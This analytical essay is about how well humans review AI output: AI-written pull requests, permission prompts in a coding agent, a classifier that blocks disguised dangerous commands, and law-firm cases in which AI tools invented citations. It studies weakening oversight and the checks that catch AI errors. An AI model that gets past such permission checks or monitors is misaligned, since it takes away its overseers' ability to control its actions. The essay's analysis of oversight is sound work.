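The company's total number of pull requests grew even faster than output per developer, to about 310 for every 100 in early 2025. If the percentages in the table apply to those totals, the number that people commented on rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. As in the earlier reviewer-capacity arithmetic, far more code went unreviewed even though reviewers were doing more work.

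The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled per reviewer. Like an unedited briefing, a silent approval doesn't show whether the reviewer checked the work. An experienced developer may read a ten-line change, find it correct and approve it without comment. But the median change grew from 35 lines to 61, so easier work probably doesn't explain all of the increase in silent approvals.

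Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusted for size, those with the company's AI label received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging. The extra comments suggest that reviewers did not treat code carelessly just because it came from AI. The extra time could reflect closer reading or a longer wait. Even if reviewers pay more attention to the AI-written changes they open, they may still open a smaller share of all changes.

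### What flat revert rates can hide

Despite the thinner review, the share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly. The share left unmerged rose from 9% to 15%, perhaps because reviewers rejected more or because developers abandoned more AI drafts that had taken little effort.

The benign explanation for the reverts is that the company lost little by changing its review process. The AI reviewers may have caught defects that people used to catch, and many of the human comments may have been about style. Developers may also have known which changes were safe to approve quickly.

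The other explanation is that more defects got through and developers discovered a smaller share of them. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 pull requests contain a serious defect. Careful review stops 80 of them, and developers later discover and revert half of the other 20, so the revert rate is 1%. If less careful review stops only 60 and developers discover and revert a quarter of the other 40, the revert rate is still 1%, but the product contains 30 undiscovered defects instead of 10.

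Developers might well discover a smaller share of bad changes if fewer of them have read the code. They may also fix a problem with a new change instead of reverting the old one, especially when AI can write the fix quickly. Rapid growth in output also lowers the revert rate, because reverts lag behind merges. If developers typically discover a bad change after three months and output doubles in that time, the revert rate will be half what it should be.

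The researchers looked for bug fixes as well as reverts. In the 7 or 14 days after an AI-labelled change merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. This is mildly reassuring, but the measure misses fixes by colleagues and defects that surface later. The researchers acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and hard-to-maintain code, and claim only that they found no sudden drop in quality.

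Further data could help decide between the two explanations. Incident reports and customer complaints, each traced to the change that caused it, would show whether merged changes caused more harm on average over the following six months. A file-level history would show whether later fixes touched the same lines. Neither would reveal defects that nobody has encountered yet, so the company would also need to search for them.

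The company could test whether its flat revert rate reflects sound review by randomly selecting some changes that would normally skip human review and having experienced engineers check them thoroughly. If the engineers rarely found anything serious, the flat rate would suggest that review was sound. If they often did, the company would know that defects were getting through without being reverted. Random selection matters because developers probably approve the easiest changes with little scrutiny, which would make light review look safer than it is. The company could also plant defects in test changes to measure how many the AI reviewers and the humans each catch.

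These findings come from one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new code repositories. The researchers consider its output gain closer to an upper bound than an average, and review may not shift to automation as quickly at other firms.

### Automated reviewers and AI developers' code

Some of the same patterns appear in public code repositories. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises a study by Duma and colleagues in which many AI-generated pull requests received no review and automated agents did a substantial part of the reviewing. The humans involved often steered the agent that wrote the code rather than independently reviewing the result.

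At the company with the doubling target, bots wrote about half of all comments on pull requests, and the researchers had to remove them before they could measure human review. A log can therefore show many comments on code that nobody has checked independently. An automated review that runs the code is more useful than one in which another model only reads it, because models can miss the same errors.

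The evidence on review effort is mixed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* also cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code, but the company's records showed no difference. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests made by people working with AI closed without explicit review, and faster than those made by people or AI alone. Contributors who did not own the code had their pull requests approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. But the maintainer of a small project may read a change and merge it without filing a formal review, which would leave no record of the check.

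In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 software practitioners, respondents said they were more likely to withhold approval from an AI-authored pull request when they remained uncertain, and that they wanted to know who was responsible for the code. Yet they reported much the same range of checks for human and AI code, so they may be stricter about accepting AI code without having a different way to tell whether it is correct.

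The leading AI laboratories keep much of their most important code private, so outsiders mostly have to study their public repositories. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 1,278 repositories from 179 prominent AI developers and 857 AI-related repositories from 45 larger organisations. By the end of the study period, at least 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI-written code. The true share is probably higher, because developers can use AI without leaving a trace.

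About 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use received a formal review from a human other than the author. The rate was typically lower for those with signs of AI use, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. This gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that much of it came from a few people who submitted many AI-written changes.

The review rate fell below 30% for contributors labelled "fleet operators" in the study, presumably people who run many AI agents at once. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before any of the study's methods detected AI-written code, so AI can't explain the whole difference between them and other developers. Public code may also be a poor guide to how a laboratory reviews code for its own models, which could get much stricter or much lighter checks.

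### Approving what an agent does next

AI coding agents also run commands, such as deleting a file or installing a package, and may ask the user's permission first. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, and presents the figure as a sign that manual review can become habitual. The figure is self-reported, and Anthropic gave it while explaining why it had made an automatic alternative the default on several plans.

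Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands. The 97% approval rate could therefore come from careful users who sometimes prefer a different command, or from careless users who approve almost everything.

In a test using known dangerous commands, human testers caught a disguised one in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%, according to the software site Hyrax, which relays Anthropic's figures. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier, a program that decides which commands to block, caught 89%. These are the developer's own results on commands chosen for a test. Judging the classifier also requires its false alarm rate, because a program that blocked every command would catch 100%.

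Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them for whole tasks, a much higher rate than for individual prompts. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and approve individual prompts by reflex. That may be right, but a plan also gives people more to disagree with, and a user can reject a safe plan because she wants the work done differently.

Approval rates also leave out supervision that happens between prompts. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes another Anthropic study, which found that experienced users were more likely to let the agent act without approving each step. They also interrupted it more often, stepping in when something seemed wrong. A log that counted only approvals would omit these interruptions and make experienced users look less careful than beginners.

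## Case reports: when staff skipped the policy and who answered for it

Law firms supply many of the best-documented escaped errors because, when a lawyer's brief cites an invented case, a judge can order her to set out who used the AI tool, who checked the citations and what her firm's policy required. Nobody usually has to explain an entry in a log this way. Two cases from 2026 are especially useful because both firms already had the written rules and training that many employers lack.

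### Leiske v. Kidd

According to Legal 500's *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (2026), the Delaware law firm Richards, Layton & Finger barred unapproved generative AI tools in March 2023 and formed a working group in 2024 to evaluate products. In July 2025 it adopted a full policy that required an experienced lawyer to review AI output for accuracy and completeness. More than 200 employees had completed the firm's ethics training by January 2026.

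Richard Rollo, a senior partner, chaired the firm's AI subcommittee. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that he was leading a pilot of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool that the firm had not approved for general use. In January 2026 he used it on a brief in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute in Delaware's Court of Chancery over the advance payment of legal fees. Lori Will, the judge who dealt with the errors, set out most of the dates in an order that July (*Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, 2026) and described how the events began in her November judgment.

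1. Rollo used the tool to draft and condense arguments.
2. He gave the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal.
3. On 22 January he filed the brief under his signature without verifying the authorities himself.
4. On 27 January the opposing lawyers pointed out invented citations, quotations and legal propositions.
5. On 28 January he admitted that he had used AI, attributed the oversight to a paralegal's review, and filed a corrected brief.
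6. The opposing lawyers listed the errors that remained. On 29 January he complained that they should have talked to him before going to the court, and insisted that the cases were real and supported his arguments.

The correction failed because Rollo removed the quotation marks around the invented quotations but kept the sentences as descriptions of the law. One of them stated that people with a duty to act for an organisation almost always have financial interests aligned with it. The brief cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, a real 2002 decision about someone using corporate funds for personal benefit, but Will found no such idea in it. Automated checks would pass this citation because the case is real and the correction left no quoted words to search for.

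Lawyers can make much the same mistake before filing. In *Pennantia v. Rose Cay Maritime*, a federal case in New York, the lead lawyer used a legal database to confirm that the cited cases were real and relevant. But nobody compared the quotations with the opinions word for word, according to the lawyers' explanation in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Reminder* (2025).

Rollo's clients won the underlying dispute on 2 February, but Will kept the AI matter open. In July she ordered Rollo and the firm to show why she should not sanction them. She asked who had entered the prompts, what instructions the paralegal had received, which databases the checkers had used, whether any lawyer had read the cited text, and whether the paralegal's corrections had reached the final version. The firm also had to describe its AI policies and explain how it had told Rollo about them. Her questions would make a good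 template for a firm's record of its checks, so that it would not have to reconstruct the answers six months later.

Rollo and the firm apologised and asked Will not to impose sanctions, as Krebs (2026) reported in *Richards Layton Apologizes For AI Errors In Chancery Case*. On 13 November, without an evidentiary hearing, she fined Rollo $2,500, to be paid personally. He had at first deflected blame and left errors in place, but she weighed this against his later acceptance of full responsibility and his long record before the court. She saw no point in ordering more training, because he had already completed several AI ethics programmes and led the firm's own.

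She did not penalise the firm. She thought it had done "the right thing" and should not be punished because one lawyer bypassed its controls.

### Sullivan & Cromwell's emergency motion

On 9 April 2026, the Wall Street law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in New York's federal bankruptcy court for the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. A week later, Andrew Dietderich, who co-heads the firm's restructuring group, learned that the motion contained errors. Another law firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, had found them, according to Carrier Management (2026). Dietderich phoned Boies Schiller on 17 April to thank it and apologise, then wrote to the judge the next day.

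The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Hallucinations in Filing by a Top Law Firm* (2026) reproduces the substance of his letter. Lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell had to complete two training modules before they could use generative AI, and the firm tracked and verified completion. The firm trained them to "trust nothing and verify everything" and warned that failing to verify output independently broke its policy. The office manual repeated the instruction and applied it to every answer and citation. The firm also had a process for reviewing legal citations, whether or not AI was involved.

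Dietderich acknowledged that staff had not followed the AI policy and that the citation review had not caught the invented citations. The policy depended on lawyers checking the tool's output, but the citation review should have caught a false citation even if the reviewer didn't know anyone had used AI.

The citation review also missed errors that the firm attributed wholly or partly to manual work. This suggests a more general problem beyond the plausibility of AI errors, such as a rushed review or one that covered only part of the motion. Invented cases are also among the easiest errors to catch, because a reviewer who tries to open one won't find it.

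Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026) counts roughly 40 corrections across several filings. Some fixed wrong volume numbers or quotations that did not appear in the cited cases, but others fixed the formatting of references, so the total is not a count of hallucinations.

The letter leaves out most of what an investigator would want to know. Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* notes that Dietderich did not name the tool. He also did not say who drafted the passages or how long the reviewers had. The emergency motion suggests haste, but he did not blame the deadline. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a reviewer skipped the check or did it badly. The firm itself described its rules as "clear and rigorous", in a letter to a judge who could have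 punished it.

Legal commentator David Lat guessed that an associate, a more junior lawyer, had made the mistake, but Dietderich took responsibility without blaming any individual. Lat noted that Boies Schiller had also submitted filings with AI errors the year before. By 21 April, Sullivan & Cromwell was considering changes to its training and review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026).

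### A ban that the judges never saw

A firm that bans AI has to show that it applied the ban in practice. In *Douglas v. Deutsche Bank*, a foreclosure appeal in the District of Columbia, the judges could not find several cases cited in the bank's brief. ComplexDiscovery's *D.C.’s highest court struck a brief over four fake citations* reports that four of the cases did not exist, and that a lawyer filing her first appellate brief admitted she had used Google's AI search tool to find cases and had not verified the results.

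Her firm told the court that it prohibited employees from using AI to draft legal documents and covered the rule in initial and annual training. It did not supply the policy or explain what the two other lawyers listed on the brief had done to review it, though it accepted that somebody should have reviewed the brief further.

The wording of the ban may also have been a problem. The lawyer used the tool to find authorities, and an employee could honestly believe that a rule against AI drafting does not cover searching. If the tool is built into an ordinary search engine, she may not think of it as the kind of AI her annual training covered.

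The firm proposed leaving the brief on file with the false citations blacked out. The judges considered this hardly a sanction. On 3 September 2026 they struck out the whole brief and referred the matter to the disciplinary authorities, without deciding whether anyone had broken an ethical rule. Senior Judge Stephen Glickman agreed with the order but wrote separately, noting that losing the brief penalised an innocent client.

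Glickman also warned that real citations that do not support the text may be more dangerous than invented ones, because they pass a quick check. His own opinion contained an example. He quoted figures from another court's opinion on unreliable citations for how often two legal research tools hallucinate, 17% for Westlaw's and 33% for Lexis's. According to ComplexDiscovery, the original study has them the other way round.

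### A report, a draft policy and a chatbot

Consultants and governments have made similar errors outside court. Australia's employment department paid Deloitte about A$440,000 for a report on its welfare compliance system, which it published in 2025. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found that the report cited works that did not exist and attributed a made-up quotation to a judge. Deloitte's corrected version disclosed that the team had used a GPT-4o tool licensed by the department, and the firm repaid the last instalment of its fee. The department had approved the tool, but this did not prevent the false references.

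South Africa's government withdrew a draft national AI policy in 2026 because its reference list contained invented sources. Withdrawal was harsher than issuing a corrected edition, as Deloitte did, but it avoided asking the public to comment on proposals with unreliable evidence.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia in 2024, involved no reviewer. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Air Canada's website chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare later. The airline's policy, on another page of the same site, did not allow this. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told him, but the tribunal disagreed and awarded him about C$812, including interest and fees.

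Moffatt could have checked the chatbot's answer, which linked to the page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another. Customers don't take on the duty to check when an organisation removes its own employee from the process.

| Case | Policy in place | Tool approved | Who was to check | Deadline | Who found the error | Who bore the cost |
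|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Leiske v. Kidd* | Yes, with documented training | Only on trial | Junior lawyer and paralegal, with the partner responsible | None blamed | Opposing lawyers | The partner, who paid $2,500 |
| Sullivan & Cromwell | Yes, with tracked training | Not disclosed | The lawyers using AI, then citation reviewers | Emergency motion, though the partner did not blame it | Boies Schiller Flexner | The firm's reputation, and its clients through delay |
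| *Douglas v. Deutsche Bank* | The firm reported a ban on AI drafting | Unclear, since the ban concerned drafting | The lawyer who drafted the brief | None blamed | The judges | The client, who lost the brief |
| Deloitte Australia | Unclear | Yes, licensed by the client | Deloitte | None blamed | An outside academic | Deloitte, through part of its fee |
| South Africa's draft policy | Unclear | Unclear | The government | Unclear | Outside readers | The government, which withdrew the draft |
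| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | A correct fare policy, but no known check on answers | Yes, the airline's own | Nobody before each answer | Instant replies | The customer | The airline, about C$812 |

Outsiders found the error in every row, because an error that staff catch before release does not become a case.

### Opponents as the last check

Lawyers already had a strong incentive to look up their opponents' citations. Barago (2026), in *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street*, reports that several courts have now awarded legal fees to lawyers who identified AI errors in an opponent's filings. In *Williams v. Honl*, an Oregon appeal, the respondent's lawyers found several false citations in the opening brief, and the appellant then had to ask permission to replace it.

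Judges may also refuse an award to lawyers who fail to check an opponent's citations. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* explains that American lawyers have no general duty to investigate everything an opponent files. But in *Noland v. Land of the Free*, the court declined to make an award to lawyers who had not noticed their opponent's fabricated citations until the court raised them.

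This arrangement shifts the work of checking, and its cost, to the opponent. If a lawyer skips three hours of citation checks and the opponent spends three hours finding the errors, nobody has saved any time overall. The opponent may also waste hours answering arguments that the first lawyer later withdraws, as happened in a patent case before the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware. Fee awards compensate the opponent only if someone finds the error and a judge decides to make the other side pay.

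An analyst's market briefing has no opposing party to check it. Deloitte's report was public, and someone who knew the subject well happened to read it. The same errors in a confidential report might have gone unnoticed for years.

### What the signatory cannot delegate

Will described the duty to make a reasonable inquiry before signing as personal and nondelegable, but according to Legal 500, she accepted that senior lawyers routinely and properly rely on juniors and paralegals for citation checks. A signatory who knows that a draft contains AI-generated text must still ensure that someone has reviewed the authorities and that they support what the brief claims. If this is not done, the signatory is responsible, whoever was assigned the task.

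The order in *Douglas* stated that every lawyer from the firm who signed the brief bore some responsibility. Glickman worried that this could be read to mean each of them must personally check every citation, and he rejected that reading. He would make whoever drafts a section responsible for its citations. A trained paralegal could do an optional second check, but he thought third and fourth checks would be too expensive.

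The arithmetic supports his argument. If a brief has 60 citations and each takes three minutes to check, checking them all takes three hours. If five lawyers are named on the brief and each must check every citation, it takes 15 hours, most of it spent on citations that someone has already corrected.

Rollo would have been at fault under either approach, since he drafted with the tool and signed the brief. Fault is harder to assign when people sign work they had little chance to read. Keckley (2026) reports on another Delaware case in *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. A federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over AI-generated authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third was local counsel, who said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility anyway.

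Leniency towards him seems fair, but it would be risky as a general rule. If people are less accountable for documents they receive late, they have less reason to insist on receiving them early. A better rule would let them refuse to sign until they know who checked the citations. Even an hour before a deadline, there is time to ask that question and get an honest answer.

It makes sense to put the duty on the signatory rather than on whoever performed the check, because the signatory decides how much time the check gets. A partner can postpone a filing, cut 20 citations from a brief or assign a colleague to help, but a paralegal usually can't. In the earlier cost model, making the partner pay raises the decision-maker's share of the loss.

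Without such a duty, blame can easily fall on junior staff. Rollo blamed a paralegal in the first letter. In a case before the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, a lawyer admitted that she had wrongly relied on others' work, and she dismissed her firm's junior attorney. Ben Green's warning that front-line staff take the blame for failed oversight applies here too. The junior attorney may well have been careless, but dismissing her does not give her replacement any more time.

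In *Mercante v. Tarzia*, a federal judge in Brooklyn found that a lawyer had violated Rule 11 by citing an invented case, but imposed no sanction. Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn't An Excuse* (2026) explains that sanctions under the rule are discretionary and should be no harsher than needed to deter a repeat. Much of the deterrent effect may come from publicity, since a senior partner can easily afford a $2,500 penalty but would probably be far more concerned about being named in the judgment.

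### Does excusing the firm reward control or paperwork?

Delaware's version of Rule 11 makes a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless there are exceptional circumstances. Will drew on the supervision duty in Rule 5.1 and the American Bar Association's Opinion 512 to decide whether to excuse Richards Layton. She asked whether the firm had made reasonable efforts to ensure compliance, and concluded that it had.

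One argument for this result is that the firm adopted its ban, its policy and most of its training before the faulty brief, so it did not produce them to impress a judge. Its policy also did more than tell staff to review output, because it required the reviewer to be an experienced lawyer. No firm can watch every partner work, and if courts punished firms equally whether or not they had tried to prevent errors, firms would have less reason to spend money on prevention. Because the fine was Rollo's personally, he also couldn't share it with his partners as a business expense.

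There is much less evidence that the controls worked. A policy, a working group and an attendance list show what the firm asked of its lawyers, but not how many briefs received a proper citation check or how many false citations the checkers caught. The person who bypassed the controls also ran the committee responsible for them, so any colleague who questioned his use of the tool would have been challenging the firm's own authority on the subject. His training was so thorough that Will considered more of it redundant, which suggests that a lack of training was not the problem.

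The failure also involved the firm's own process, not just one partner evading its system. The junior lawyer and the paralegal worked for the firm, and the citation check was part of its ordinary process. Either they missed the false quotations, or they caught some and their corrections never reached the final brief. Both would be weaknesses in how the firm handled filings, and could affect another partner's briefs.

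Sullivan & Cromwell said it controlled access to AI tools, tracked training, had an explicit rule on verification and ran a separate citation review. False citations still got past both the rule and the review and into a motion. A court that excused Richards Layton because of its policy and training would struggle to find Sullivan & Cromwell's inadequate on paper. If a policy and a training course count as exceptional circumstances, the exception could soon cover most large firms, and joint responsibility would fall mainly on small firms with no written policy.

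Will also decided the matter based on affidavits, which are sworn written statements. Krebs (2026) reported in *Richards Layton Under Fire Amid Bid To Avoid AI Sanctions* that another law firm had asked in August to submit more facts about what it called inconsistencies in Richards Layton's attempt to avoid sanctions. This was only an allegation, and a full hearing might have been out of proportion to a $2,500 fine. But a firm's sworn description of its policies is weaker evidence than a test of whether people follow them.

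Other judges have been less forgiving towards employers. In *Aguilar v. The Crawford Group*, a federal judge in Massachusetts found errors in about half of the citations in one lawyer's brief. She removed him from the case and ordered his firm to pay the other side's fees, according to Goble's *AI Made It Up. The Lawyer Signed His Name*. In *Douglas*, the court criticised the firm even though it had described its ban. Glickman added that supervisors may be accountable if they neglected training and oversight.

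A court could still excuse well-run firms but require better evidence that they are well run. It might ask a firm for the citation records from 50 recent filings of the court's choosing. If the firm has none, its staff probably seldom follow the review rule. If it has all 50 and they show no errors, the court could ask for a test with planted errors. A firm whose checkers found 18 of 20 planted errors would deserve much more credit than one with 200 training certificates.

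A drawback of demanding records is that managers who fear a court could use them against the firm may prefer not to keep any. Judges could reduce this fear by treating a record of errors caught before filing as a sign of good supervision. The existing approach gives firms a reason to write policies and run courses, which is better than nothing, but almost no reason to find out whether their checks catch anything.

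Outside legal practice, work may not carry an individual's signature. Air Canada bore its liability alone, and a consultancy's client will normally pursue the firm rather than the analyst. The firm then has to decide internally who answers for an error. It could follow the sensible part of the court decisions and hold whoever released the document responsible, provided that person also controlled how much time there was to check it.

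### A thousand cases and no error rate

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps the best-known public database of court cases involving AI hallucinations. By April 2026 it contained more than a thousand cases, according to Above the Law. Many of these involve people representing themselves, who have no employer, policy or reviewer, so the total is not a count of failures by law firms.

The database has no entry for a false citation that somebody deleted before filing, so its thousand cases don't show how often checks fail. Suppose that 1,000 drafts with false citations from AI tools reached a court. Checks would have missed 91% of the faulty drafts if there were 1,100 to begin with, but only 1% if there were 100,000.

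Dividing the cases by all court filings would not solve the problem. It would give the share of filings with a known error, which depends on how often lawyers use AI, how often the tools are wrong and how often checks fail. A low share could mean that few lawyers used the tools.

The count of escaped errors is incomplete as well. A false citation enters the database only if an opponent or judge notices it, the court mentions it in a ruling or order, and Charlotin learns of it. If people notice only half of the false citations filed, 1,000 known cases would mean 2,000 actual ones. The unnoticed ones probably include more of the subtle errors, such as citing a real case that does not support the argument.

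For the same reason, a rising total doesn't prove that lawyers are becoming more careless. More of them may be using AI, or opponents may be looking harder for errors now that some courts pay them for it. New software that detects false citations could double the known cases in a year when actual errors fell.

The cases also cannot show that policies are useless, even if most of them come from firms that have one. Suppose that 80 of 100 firms have an AI policy and produce 60 cases, while the other 20 produce 40. Most cases would then involve a firm with a policy, even though those firms would average 0.75 cases each and the others would average two. The policies might be preventing many errors, or more careful firms might be more likely to write them. The Richards Layton and Sullivan & Cromwell cases show only that a firm can have a detailed policy and still file invented law.

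A court could estimate what share of filings cite invented authorities, including those no opponent noticed, by picking 500 filings at random and checking every citation. If five contained an invented authority, the true share would probably lie between about 0.3% and 2.3%. The court still wouldn't know how many errors lawyers had caught before filing. Only the firms could supply that number, and only if their reviewers had recorded what they found.
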